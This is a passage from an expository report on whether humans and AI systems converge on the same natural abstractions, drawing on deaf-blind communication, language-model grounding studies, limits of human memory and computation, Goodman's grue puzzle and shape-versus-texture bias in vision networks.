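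Deaf-blind people can also receive words by feeling the hand of someone who spells them out letter by letter. *Study of the Tactual and Visual Reception of Fingerspelling* (1990) found that experienced users did this with excellent accuracy at two to six letters per second. A choice among 26 letters carries at most 4.7 bits, so fingerspelling at these speeds carries at most about 28 bits per second. A photograph contains far more information than that, but the rate is enough for conversation because speakers summarize what they describe instead of conveying every detail.

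Deaf-blind people in the United States have since developed their own tactile language, protactile. Gagne and Broadway (2025), in *From Contact to Conversation*, trace it to Seattle in 2007. An organisation serving deaf-blind people had hired so many deaf-blind staff that it couldn't find enough interpreters for its meetings, so the staff decided to communicate with one another directly. Many of them knew American Sign Language, but it works poorly by touch. Its signs for "mother" and "father" differ only in whether the hand is at the chin or the forehead, and someone feeling the hand can't easily tell where it is.

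Protactile speakers replaced these signs with new ones, which they make on the listener's body. For "mother" the speaker draws the fingers together, and for "father" the speaker starts with the fingers closed and opens them. To describe someone walking, the speaker walks two fingers along the listener's arm.

The signs changed in protactile because some distinctions that are easy to see are hard to feel by hand, but the concepts of mother, father and walking stayed the same. This suggests that such concepts don't depend on the sense through which people communicate them. It is weaker evidence about how people acquire concepts, because the people who created protactile already knew other languages. Children who learn protactile as their first language would be a better test.

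### What language models recover from text

Deaf-blind people still have touch, smell and taste, whereas a language model trained only on text has no senses. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with existing ratings by several thousand people. Seven of the rated features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, didn't concern any particular sense. Six concerned the senses, and five concerned actions with parts of the body. For "flower", for example, raters judged how much people experience flowers by smell, or through actions with the torso. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

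Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with one another. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven general features, they found no sign that the models did worse. The same was true of 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for bodily actions, and all six involved GPT-4. The two text-only models fell short on every sensory and bodily feature. This is a poor result because the standard is lenient. Individual people's ratings are noisy, so a model that gives something close to the average answer can match a person better than a second person does.

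Images probably supplied some of the missing information. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly in features closely related to vision, and the strength of that relation explained about 70% of the variation in its improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, it explained only 26%. The newer models may also have differed in size and in the text they learned from, and their developers have published too little for outsiders to separate these effects.

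The same lack of information complicates Hauptman and colleagues' study. They also gave their colour-guessing task to GPT-4, and its guesses correlated at 0.5 with those of blind and sighted people alike. They describe their version as trained only on text, but Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 among the models that learned from images. If it did, its success may partly reflect those images rather than language alone. All these models are also several generations old, so their failures don't establish the limits of learning from text.

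Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the especially poor results on bodily actions. Writers may not mention which parts of the body they use, in which case more explicit descriptions would help. Or this knowledge may depend on having a body, in which case such descriptions might not help. The ratings can't show which explanation is right. They also measure knowledge of human experience more than knowledge of the world. A model that gives wrong ratings for how much people use their torsos on a swing may still accurately represent what a swing is and how it moves. It lacks a fact about human bodies, and even a defender of natural abstractions wouldn't expect every learner to have such learner-relative knowledge.

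### Knowing about colours and telling them apart

Let C be the colour of a fruit, O a person's own observations of it, and Y whether it is ripe. Knowing what the colour implies means knowing P(Y | C), whereas telling colours apart means being able to estimate C from O. Many blind people know a lot about what colours imply but can't tell one from another. *Consensus Paper* gives the example of a person blind from birth who tries to match a shirt to a pair of trousers. This person may know that red is closer to orange than to green, but still can't choose the shirt. A colour camera, by contrast, can separate red from blue but contains no information about what either colour implies.

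A sighted friend can tell a blind person C in a single word, and the blind person can then use everything they know about that colour. The friend plays the same role as the filter does for the grey camera. Physicists likewise rely on instruments to study radio waves, which they can't see. For most purposes, then, people don't need to sense a quantity directly, as long as they know what it implies and have a reliable source of measurements.

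They do need some way to check that source. If a blind person had only one friend, who called every ripe banana blue and every unripe one yellow, the person could learn to pick ripe bananas without ever discovering the mistake. A second friend who used the words normally would expose it. If the first friend guessed instead, the person could find out alone, because the reports would no longer predict how the bananas taste. People who rely on a machine's sensors likewise need a second instrument, or effects they can observe themselves.

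## Whether human memory and computation suffice

A person with the right instruments still has to work out what the readings mean and remember the result. Some learners have too little computation and memory for that, so the hypothesis does not apply to them. It also would not apply to a learner with unlimited computation and memory, because such a learner would not need abstractions.

### Why a learner needs limits

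In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth considers a model that simulates a forest molecule by molecule. It can predict everything the trees will do, but no part of it represents "tree", so anyone who wanted to point to a tree in it would first have to specify which molecules belong together. Wentworth argues that a summary saves a learner from passing huge amounts of information around inside its model. The simulation passes all of it around anyway, so it gains nothing from a summary. He expected real systems to lack the capacity for such a simulation for the foreseeable future.

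In his interview with Filan, he argued that no learner could have that capacity for the whole world. Learners are made of atoms, and a learner's atoms can't encode the states of all the other atoms in the universe unless the rest of the universe has some extremely simple structure. A human body has about 10²⁸ atoms and the Earth about 10⁵⁰, so a person-sized computer that stored one bit in every atom would have about one bit for every 10²² atoms of the planet.

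People are clearly limited enough to need abstractions, and so is any machine that has to deal with the world at large. It is less clear that people have enough memory and computation for all the abstractions such a machine might use.

### Abstractions too large for a brain

The hypothesis, as Chan and colleagues state it, makes an exception for abstractions too complex for a human brain. Wentworth makes the same exception in a comment, where he says he expects AI systems to use the kinds of concepts that people can use, at least until their hardware is large enough to handle abstractions that "literally can't fit in a human brain". Nobody has estimated how many natural abstractions are that large, so it is hard to know how much the exception weakens the hypothesis.

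Wentworth gives the DNA shared by similar trees as an example of a summary too large for a brain. This DNA is a good candidate for a natural abstraction because one tree's cells carry a lot of information about the other trees. But even a poplar, whose genome is small for a tree, has over 400 million letters of DNA, or more than 800 million bits at two bits a letter.

Wentworth points out that people can still recognise that such a summary exists, name it, and reason about how to estimate it or what it would predict. He calls this having a pointer to the abstraction without following the pointer. People can also keep learning about what they point to. When they saw cells in wood under a microscope, they didn't conclude that the things they had been calling trees were something else.

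A pointer is enough for some purposes. Someone who asks an AI system to preserve a species of poplar can refer to its genome without knowing any of the sequence. But if the system replies that a certain combination of 5,000 letters will make the trees vulnerable to a fungus, the pointer doesn't help the person check this claim.

The commenter Wentworth was replying to raised the more awkward possibility that a learner without room for a whole summary has to drop part of it, and that the best part to drop depends on what the learner wants. Suppose a natural summary consists of ten independent, equally informative numbers, and each learner has room for three. There are 120 ways to choose three numbers from ten, and two learners who chose at random would have no number in common 29% of the time. Tight limits on memory therefore make Harwood's view more plausible, because learners in the same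 world can end up with different concepts just because they have different goals.

How much people can hold in mind at once also depends on which abstractions they already have. In a 2001 review, the psychologist Nelson Cowan put the limit of short-term memory at about four items, but one item can contain a lot of information. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), by Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, describes a student who could repeat about seven random digits at first and nearly 80 after 230 hours of practice. He was a keen runner and remembered many of the digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the record for the mile. These abstractions did not help him with letters, of which he could repeat only about six.

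### Information that a learner cannot extract

An abstraction can be small enough for a learner to remember but too hard for it to compute. The following example, made for this report, separates the information a learner has from what it can compute. Someone chooses a prime number p, then chooses two larger primes, q and r, independently of each other. The learner may see one or both of the products X₁ = pq and X₂ = pr. For instance, if p = 101, q = 103 and r = 107, then X₁ = 10,403 and X₂ = 10,807.

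The shared prime p is an exact natural latent, meaning that Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy and mediation errors are both zero. Each product has only one prime factorization, and p is its smaller factor, so p can be recovered from either product alone. This makes p redundant. Given p, the products depend only on q and r, which are independent, so p also mediates between the products.

With numbers this small, p is easy to find. A learner who sees only 10,403 can try dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and will succeed with 101, the 26th prime. A learner who sees both numbers can find their greatest common divisor by Euclid's method, which repeatedly divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder:

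10,807 − 10,403 = 404

10,403 − 25 × 404 = 303

404 − 303 = 101

303 − 3 × 101 = 0

The last remainder before zero, 101, is the shared prime.

Now suppose the primes have about 300 digits each. No published method would let an ordinary computer factor X₁ in a reasonable time, and much internet encryption relies on this. Euclid's method needs only about 600 divisions, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Yet a learner who sees only X₁ has the same information about p as one who sees both numbers, because X₁ alone determines p.

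The two products now share nearly 1,000 bits of information. As far as anyone knows, a learner with an ordinary computer who has seen only X₁ can't find the abstraction, p, and can use almost none of the shared information to predict the digits of X₂. When X₂ arrives, the learner can still recognise it as a partner of X₁ by running Euclid's method. If someone else suggests a value for p, the learner can check it with a single division, so the abstraction is easy to learn once shown.

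*Mining Your Ps and Qs* (2012) describes a real case like this. Heninger and colleagues collected encryption keys from millions of internet servers. Each key was the product of two large primes, but some devices had used poor random numbers to choose their primes, so different keys sometimes shared one. By comparing the keys, the researchers worked out the private keys of about 0.5% of the secure web servers they found, which they could not have done from any single key.

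Whether a learner can find p depends on the kind of computer it has as well as the computer's size. A large enough quantum computer could quickly find p from X₁ alone, using a method that Peter Shor published in 1994. These numbers are designed to hide their causes, unlike most things people want to understand, so the example doesn't indicate how often a learner has the information and can't extract it. But the definition of a natural latent allows such cases, because it requires only that each part contain the information.

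### Structure as a limited observer sees it

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of information that accounts for an observer's computing limits. It too uses primes as an example. A model that reads two primes and then their product can predict the product by multiplying, whereas a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the primes. In standard information theory, the total information is the same in either order.

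Their measure starts from a time limit, T. An observer can describe data X by giving a program P that assigns probabilities to possible data, followed by whatever further bits are needed to pick out X. The program must be able to work out those probabilities, and to generate examples, within the time limit. Its length is |P| bits, and the rest of the description takes log₂ 1/P(X) bits. Let P* be the program that makes the expected total as small as possible. Then

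S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

S_T is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with this time limit can find in the data. H_T is the amount of information that still looks random to that observer.

The same data can look different to observers with different amounts of computing time. A good pseudorandom generator turns a short secret key into a long string of bits. An observer with unlimited time could try every key and find that the string contains no more information than the key. Finzi and colleagues prove that an observer whose time grows only as some fixed power of the string's length sees the string as almost entirely random, with almost no structure.

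They also trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that all change at once by a simple rule. The models had to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under one rule, the pattern was so regular that the models soon predicted it perfectly, and under another they made no progress. Under a third, rule 54, they kept improving slowly and learned much of the structure.

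Rule 54 also provides an experimental case of a learner that no longer needs its abstractions once it has enough computation. The rule produces patterns that move along the row and collide, and a learner can use them to predict later rows without computing every step. Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that could work through the rows in between. As they allowed more computation, the best model at first contained more structure. Past a certain point, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, and the amount of structure fell sharply. The likely explanation is that these models had learned the simple rule and had enough computation to apply it repeatedly, so they no longer needed to represent the moving patterns. Finzi and colleagues inferred this from the amount of structure, a measure that doesn't identify the concepts a model uses.

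They consider this result unusual. For natural data and realistic amounts of computation, they expect a more powerful observer to find more structure. If they're right, a machine with more computing power than a person is more likely to have concepts the person lacks than to do without concepts.

Their experiment with chess games is closer to this usual case. Some models read the moves of each game and then the final position, while others read the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. The reverse order was harder to predict, but the models learned more structure from it and were later better at judging which side was ahead. With little computation, the order made no difference, probably because the models learned only surface patterns common to both. A learner may therefore need a certain amount of computing power before it can learn some abstractions.

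On other problems, even a huge advantage in computation helps very little. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues hid some of an automaton's starting cells from the model. The computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as expected if it was trying every combination. If each further cell doubles the work, a machine with a thousand times a person's computing power can handle only about ten more hidden cells. People are therefore most likely to lack abstractions that take more computation than a brain can manage, but not exponentially more.

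*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines epiplexity in a second way, as the mutual information between a learner's internal state and the hidden structure of its environment. According to the paper, a learner with a larger budget or a richer inductive bias can encode more of this structure. But by this definition, a learner that has merely memorised X₁ already has all the information about p. The definition with a time limit suits questions about people better, because it counts only structure that the learner can use.

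### What reading times show about larger learners

Language models allow a different kind of test. Researchers can vary a model's size and training and check whether its predictions come to resemble a person's. People read more slowly when a word is unexpected. A word's surprisal measures how unexpected it is for a model, and equals log₂ 1/P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the word given the words before it. If models' predictions became steadily more like people's as the models improved, the best models' surprisal should predict reading times best.

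In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit...*, however, Oh and Schuler (2022) found that the better a model predicted text, the worse its surprisal matched human reading times. They compared five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models with two sets of reading times. Surprisal from the larger models predicted that people would read names faster than they do, and words such as modal verbs and conjunctions more slowly than they do. Oh and Schuler suggest that larger models memorise sequences from their training data, so a name that slows a person down has low surprisal for the model.

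Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied model size and the amount of training data separately. Most models predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens, or pieces of words, and then got worse. The decline seemed to come mainly from the amount of training data, though models with too little capacity also predicted poorly. Two billion tokens is far more language than people get, since a person would have to take in about 200,000 words a day for twenty years to reach it.

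Oh, Yue and Schuler reported in 2024 that the mismatch between large models' predictions and human reading is strongest for rare words, which the models predict too accurately. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), Kuribayashi and colleagues took predictions from the models' intermediate layers instead of the final one. With the right layer, larger models matched human reading at least as well as smaller ones did. A large model's intermediate layers may therefore produce predictions much like a person's, and its later layers may then improve them with knowledge that the person lacks.

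Memory and experience clearly affect what a learner expects, but these studies are only weak evidence about abstractions. A model and a person may assign different probabilities to the name "Aristotle" coming next and still use it to refer to the same man. The results are more of a problem for Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, because it assumes that two learners make the same predictions about the observables, and large models and people often make different predictions when the observables are words.

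### Whether some problems are closed to human minds

Some thinkers argue that human minds also have limits that more time and memory wouldn't remove. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people may be able to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond our abilities. Rats, for example, can learn many mazes, but he says they can't learn one in which they must turn at every prime-numbered fork, because they can't form the concept of a prime. Chomsky sees no reason why humans, who are also animals, shouldn't have limits of their own.

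In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that human minds are "cognitively closed" to the property of the brain that explains consciousness, meaning that our ways of forming concepts can't reach it. He thinks the property is an ordinary natural one, and that a differently built mind might find the explanation simple. We observe our experiences only through introspection and the brain only through perception, and he argues that neither can lead to a concept that connects the two.

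If McGinn is right about a property that is also a natural abstraction, people don't qualify as learners of it in any of the three senses. They don't use it, can't find it and couldn't learn it if someone explained it. But it is hard to see how anyone could give a clear example. People can describe the problem the rat can't solve only because they can solve it themselves, and they can't tell a problem that no human could solve from one that nobody has solved yet.

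The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. Part of his argument is that a universal computer can run any program given enough time and memory, and a person with pencil and paper can do whatever such a computer does. He concludes that another mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory, and that people can build machines to supply both. He thinks that believing some things can be understood only by a higher intelligence is little better than believing in the supernatural.

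The computing part of this argument shows that people can in principle carry out any computation, but Deutsch also needs them to be able to form any concept, and that doesn't follow. Someone who worked through an alien mind's program by hand would get the alien's answers but might not understand them. The work would also be impractical, since a program of a trillion steps would take about 32,000 years at one step per second.

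Wolfram draws a similar distinction in *What If We Had Bigger Brains*. He holds that many kinds of systems, once above some low threshold, can do computation as sophisticated as any there is. If only that mattered, he writes, there would be little to say about minds larger than ours. But brains do particular kinds of computation, so he thinks it is still worth asking what new abilities a brain might have with far more connections than the human brain's roughly 10¹⁴.

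A participant in the discussion of *why do people think humans are stupid* takes the middle position that people may be the dumbest universal learners, but are still universal learners. On this view, the only concepts nobody can fully grasp are those too large for human working memory, and people have ways to get around that limit. This is more plausible than the idea that one person can grasp every concept unaided, and it makes the dispute depend on how well the aids work.

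### Notebooks, computers and groups

Writing lets a person store far more than they can remember, but they still have to take it in a little at a time. Whether this is enough depends on how the parts of a concept are connected. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each of which relies on at most three earlier results. A person who can hold four items in mind can check the whole argument by looking up the results for each step in a notebook. If each step relied on 300 earlier results, the notebook could still hold them all, but the person couldn't follow a single step unless someone could summarise the 300 results in three or four.

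One commenter in an online debate about the limits of intelligence describes the worst case, a concept that takes 100,000 pages to write down. Nobody can understand any page without having most of the others in mind, and there is no useful shorter version. The commenter only suggests that such concepts may exist. If natural abstractions are generally small, as Wentworth believes, most of them are nothing like this. But the summary of a complicated system may be tiny compared with the system and still be far too long and interdependent for a person to understand.

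A computer can do more than a notebook because it can work on what it stores. A biologist can't memorize a poplar's genome but can use a computer to search it for a gene in seconds. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that such aids can count as part of a person's mind. They describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook, including the address of a museum he wants to visit. Because he always has the notebook with him and trusts it without question, they say he knows the address in much the same way as someone who remembers it.

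But if every reliable aid counts, the condition on memory and computation becomes too easy to meet. A person with constant access to a trusted AI system would then have every concept the system has, however alien, and the question of whether people can understand such systems would disappear. A stricter test allows aids that store things and carry out steps the person has chosen, but requires the person to know why those steps give the right answer. Someone who only repeats a machine's answer fails this test. The biologist searching for a gene passes it, as does someone who understands why Euclid's method works on 10,403 and 10,807 and uses a computer to run it on 600-digit numbers.

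People working together can do more than any one person, even one with a notebook and a computer. About 100 mathematicians contributed to the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of every finite system of symmetries. The proof runs to more than 10,000 pages across several hundred articles, and hardly anyone has understood all of it. A smaller team has spent decades writing a shorter version, partly out of concern that the experts would die before others had learned what they know. But a student can learn the result, which is that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Together, the mathematicians have enough memory and computation for the whole proof, while many individuals have enough for the result and parts of the proof.

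A team has more memory than any of its members, but the members communicate slowly. Speech carries roughly 40 bits a second, so colleagues can share their conclusions but not everything they had in mind when they reached them. A thousand people can therefore manage a very large concept if it divides into parts that affect one another only through short summaries, but they do hardly better than one person if every part affects every other. Even when a concept divides this way, understanding it can take a long time. Mathematicians needed about half a century to complete the classification of finite simple groups, so a team's ability to understand something eventually is of little use to a person who has to judge an AI system's reasoning today.

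## Whether human inductive biases suit the world

A learner with enough observations, time and memory can still form the wrong concept if its inductive bias favours the wrong pattern among those that fit the observations. A bias that works well in one world can fail in another.

### Green, grue and innate similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the standard example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is "grue" if it is green and examined before some future date, say 1 January 2050, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for any emerald first dug up in 2050.

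Let D be the observations so far. Both rules predict D with certainty, so by Bayes' rule

P(green | D) / P(grue | D) = P(green) / P(grue)

After seeing a million green emeralds, a learner prefers green to grue exactly as strongly as it did at the start. More computing power wouldn't change this, because the calculation is already exact. Waiting until 2050 would rule out this version of grue, but not versions with later dates.

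Goodman argued that green isn't a better concept than grue just because its definition doesn't mention a date, since which definitions need a date depends on the concepts a learner starts with. He defined "bleen" as the reverse of grue, so that it covers blue things examined before 2050 and green things otherwise. A learner that starts with grue and bleen needs the date to define green, as grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise.

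Quine argued in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that people and other animals have an innate sense of which things are similar, and that nobody could learn from experience without some such sense. For example, two green stones seem more alike to us than a green one and a blue one. He credited natural selection with making this sense reliable, since creatures that generalise badly tend to die before reproducing.

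Quine's account doesn't solve Goodman's puzzle, because our ancestors all lived before 2050 and a grue-like sense of similarity would have served them just as well. But if we assume that the future will resemble the past, it gives us good reason to expect human biases to suit the things that affected our ancestors' survival, and much weaker reason to expect them to suit anything else. Quine pointed out that colour matters greatly to our innate sense of similarity but very little to physics, and he thought that science progresses partly by replacing that sense with better standards.

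### What counts as simple

A learner might try to do without an innate sense of similarity by always choosing the simplest rule that fits. One way to measure the simplicity of a rule x is by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, K(x). The length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. For any two general-purpose languages A and B,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

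where c is the same for every x. The reason is that a program in B becomes a program in A once someone puts an interpreter for B in front of it, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the program. For a large enough body of data, c is negligible.

For a small one, c can determine which rule a learner favours. Suppose two learners each give a rule of length K a starting probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ. In the first learner's language, the green rule takes 10 bits and the grue rule takes 30. The second learner's language has grue and bleen as basic words, so the green rule takes 30 bits and the grue rule takes 10. The first learner starts out favouring green by 2²⁰, or about a million to one, and the second favours grue by the same amount. Each rule's length differs by only 20 bits between the two languages, whereas an interpreter for a practical programming language can take hundreds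 of thousands of bits.

A learner with a bad language can still learn. Suppose the learners face two other rules that also differ by 20 bits, and each new observation favours the true rule by two to one. The learner with the wrong language needs 20 observations to reach even odds, and 40 to become as confident as the other learner was at the start. With a disadvantage of 1,000 bits, it would need 1,000 observations to reach even odds, far too many for a child who has to learn "apple" from one or two examples. These figures apply only to a learner that can consider every rule. No program can find the shortest description of everything, so real learners search among a limited number of candidates, and with a bad enough bias they may never consider the right rule.

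### Clusters and the choice of dimensions

The same problem arises with colours that cluster when described by red, green and blue but scatter when described by hue, saturation and lightness. In the discussion of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a critic argued that an objective measure of clusters would amount to an objectively best choice of dimensions, which nobody has established. A defender wanted to drop clusters and study every possible way of sorting the inputs into groups, along with the information each way carries. This avoids choosing dimensions but leaves a great many candidates, since even ten inputs can be sorted into groups in 115,975 ways.

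Information measures also can't distinguish green from grue. Suppose the emeralds that people examine before 2050 are all one colour, equally likely to be green or blue, and the later ones are all one colour too. Whether the later colour is always the same as the earlier one or always the opposite, we can work it out from a single early emerald, so early and late emeralds share exactly one bit of information. The measure doesn't depend on how we label the colours, so it gives no reason to prefer a learner who expects the colour to stay the same over one who expects it to change.

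Wentworth expects the choice of dimensions to matter little for a category such as dogs, because sorting animals by genome, face, fur or bark would produce the same groups. A commenter objected that we know to look at fur and barks only because we already know what dogs are like. The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why so many separate measurements agree. People had been telling dogs from cats for thousands of years before anyone could read a genome, and sorting them by genome gave the same result. That agreement is good evidence that the human bias about animals matches something in the animals.

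### Speed, temperature and their mixtures

The problem arises with Chan and colleagues' example of a rotating gear. Anyone can estimate the gear's rotation speed ω and temperature T from any small patch of it, which makes both of them redundant. But the same is true of any product of their powers, ω^α · T^β. A learner could track P = ωT and Q = ω/T instead and lose nothing, since ω = √(PQ) and T = √(P/Q), so redundancy alone gives no reason to prefer either pair.

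There is a reason to prefer ω and T once the gear interacts with other things. Suppose it turns at 10 radians per second and has a temperature of 300 kelvin, so that P = 3,000 and Q ≈ 0.033. If a flame heats it to 330 kelvin without changing its speed, a learner that tracks ω and T has to update only T. A learner that tracks P and Q has to update both, because P rises to 3,300 and Q falls to about 0.030. If the gear then drives a second one of the same size, the second gear must turn just as fast, whatever its temperature. The first learner can predict that speed from ω alone, while the other has to combine P and Q.

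Speed and temperature are therefore the better pair for a learner that prefers to change few numbers at a time and to look up few of them for each prediction. This depends both on a fact about the world, that flames and gear teeth act on different quantities, and on the learner's preference for economy. If people and neural networks both favour simple descriptions, they may converge, but only where they find the same descriptions simple.

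Wentworth answers puzzles about the choice of variables by arguing that the local structure of space and time strongly favours one way of dividing the world into parts. He thinks it makes no sense to use variables that each mix the states of five distant patches of space, since a creature's senses don't deliver the patches mixed together. The learner can describe each patch however it likes, because the choice of description doesn't change what the patches have in common. Some physicists who study how quantum systems come to behave classically also use locality to choose their variables. But locality doesn't settle the case of the gear, because a learner can read the product ωT from a single patch as easily as ω.

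Chan and colleagues doubt that locality settles even the choice of parts. Suppose two particles on a line are either both near +10 or both near −10, each with a small random error. Either particle's position reveals which side they are on, so the side is redundant information, and it explains everything the two positions have in common. Physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass, which reveals the side, and the distance between the particles, which does not. If the errors follow the same bell curve, neither of these numbers helps to predict the other, so this description of the same system has no redundant information for a latent variable to explain, and the abstraction disappears.

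Wentworth can reply that physicists work out a centre of mass from local measurements, so it is a summary of the parts rather than a rival way to choose them. This seems right for a pair of particles but is less clear for hearing, because the inner ear separates sound by frequency, which is a property of a stretch of sound rather than a single moment. Human senses therefore mix some variables before the brain receives them, though only over small fractions of a second.

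### Same labels, different abstractions

Researchers can see how much inductive bias matters by training neural networks on the labels people use and testing them on unusual images. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 pictures that each combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed these to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose it 22.1% of the time.

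People and networks had both named nearly all the ordinary photographs correctly, so the labels alone don't determine which concept a learner forms. Texture is enough to classify most ImageNet photographs. A network that could use only 9-by-9-pixel patches still had the correct label among its first five guesses 70% of the time. "Cat-shaped" and "cat-textured" both fit the original photographs, much as "green" and "grue" fit the same observations. Geirhos and colleagues then separated the two concepts by repainting every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped. When ResNet-50 learned from the repainted photographs, its preference for shape rose from 22% to 81%.

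Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this account. They point out that the misleading texture also filled the background of the pictures, which made the texture cue stronger, and that people answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. In their own test, they removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs and showed the results to networks and to 20 people. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the pictures into a fine grid and shuffled the pieces. People kept 76% on the shuffled pictures. They conclude that the network relies mainly on the shapes of small parts.

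The difference between networks and people has also shrunk. With a modern training method, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy on the shuffled pictures. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that most of the recent networks it tested use shape to separate objects from their backgrounds, and that randomising the textures made no difference to several of them. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) finds a preference for shape that the older test had missed in networks trained on captioned pictures.

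Captions may be part of the reason. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that adding guidance from language makes networks rely less on texture and more on shape. People wrote the language, so these networks may have learned a human bias from it. If they did, their agreement with us is weaker evidence that the bias suits the world.

Two learners can also agree about nearly every picture they see and still have different concepts. A well-known sign of this is the adversarial image, a picture with changes too small for people to notice that make a network mislabel it. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to bring networks closer to human vision, in which the eyes constantly move and see things at varying sharpness. Their networks received four copies of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4,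 with random shifts and noise, and combined the predictions of several layers.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their best model, which had no training on adversarial images, correctly labelled about 72% of them in a test with ten categories and 48% in a test with a hundred. When they allowed larger changes to the images, the changes made sense to people. The procedure turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and keeping the white as snow, and turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and spiky. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes this as evidence that learners converge on human-like visual concepts if their design makes them treat an object the same way at every scale.

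The evidence is weaker than it first appeared. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested the released version more thoroughly. Its accuracy on adversarial images fell from 62% to 11% with ten categories and from 48% to 14% with a hundred. Only some of the changes that caused errors still made sense to people. The training seems to have made the network's concepts more like ours in some directions but left them different in many others.

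Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for such differences by finding huge changes that a network ignores, rather than tiny changes that affect it. They started from random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity in one layer of a network as a natural picture did. They called the result a model metamer. If the network ignores the same things as people do, people should be able to recognise what the metamer depicts.

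People could usually recognise metamers made from early layers. With metamers from the last layers of ten vision networks, they did little better than chance at choosing among 16 categories, although each network classified its own metamers as well as it did the original pictures. Many of these images looked like noise. The same thing happened with networks that recognise spoken words and with vision networks that had learned without labels. Other networks also tended to misclassify the metamers that people couldn't recognise, so much of what a network ignores seems to be specific to that network.

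Bosch, Sommers and colleagues argue in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that the differences between learners are mostly systematic, and that each learner's concepts suit its own senses, goals and surroundings rather than being a failed attempt at a single best model of the world. They cite the networks' preference for texture, which is a good example because texture does predict ImageNet's labels. Metamers fit the theory less well, since it is hard to see what a network gains by treating a patch of noise as a dog. A defender of natural abstractions can dismiss differences like metamers as errors, but not differences that help a learner do its job.

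Burgert and colleagues found that the most useful kind of visual information also varies with the subject. Networks that classify everyday photographs rely most on shape, those that classify medical images rely most on colour, and those that classify satellite images rely more on texture. A human preference for shape may therefore work well for everyday objects but badly for tissue samples, which could be one reason doctors need so much training to read them.

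### Training that imitates infant vision

The human preference for shape may come partly from the order in which our vision develops. Newborns see blurred, faint and nearly colourless images, and their eyesight takes years to mature. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of visual sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision from birth to age 25. They then trained networks on pictures altered to match human vision at each age in turn, blurring them, fading the colours and removing patterns too faint for a person of that age to detect.

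ResNet-50 was trained on 1.5 million pictures in 565 categories. With ordinary training, it chose shape over texture 34% of the time. The version tuned most strongly towards shape did so 90% of the time, about the same as four-year-old children. A milder version reached 70% and recognised slightly more ordinary pictures than the standard network (65.0% against 63.0%). The method also increased the preference for shape in eight other network designs. In a separate test with shapes hidden in the layout of a scene, the most shape-oriented version found 36%, compared with 9% for the standard network and 14% for one trained on repainted photographs.

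Lu and colleagues chose their settings after trying many on a smaller set of pictures, so the close match with children's scores partly reflects that choice. Their control experiments are more informative. When they presented the same degraded pictures in random order, the preference for shape was weaker, which suggests that starting with poor vision matters. When they tested each limitation separately, reduced contrast produced a shape preference of 73%, but blur produced only 41%. This makes sense because faint patterns tend to be textures, while strong ones tend to be outlines. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) reports that a similar schedule also makes networks trained on unlabeled video more robust.

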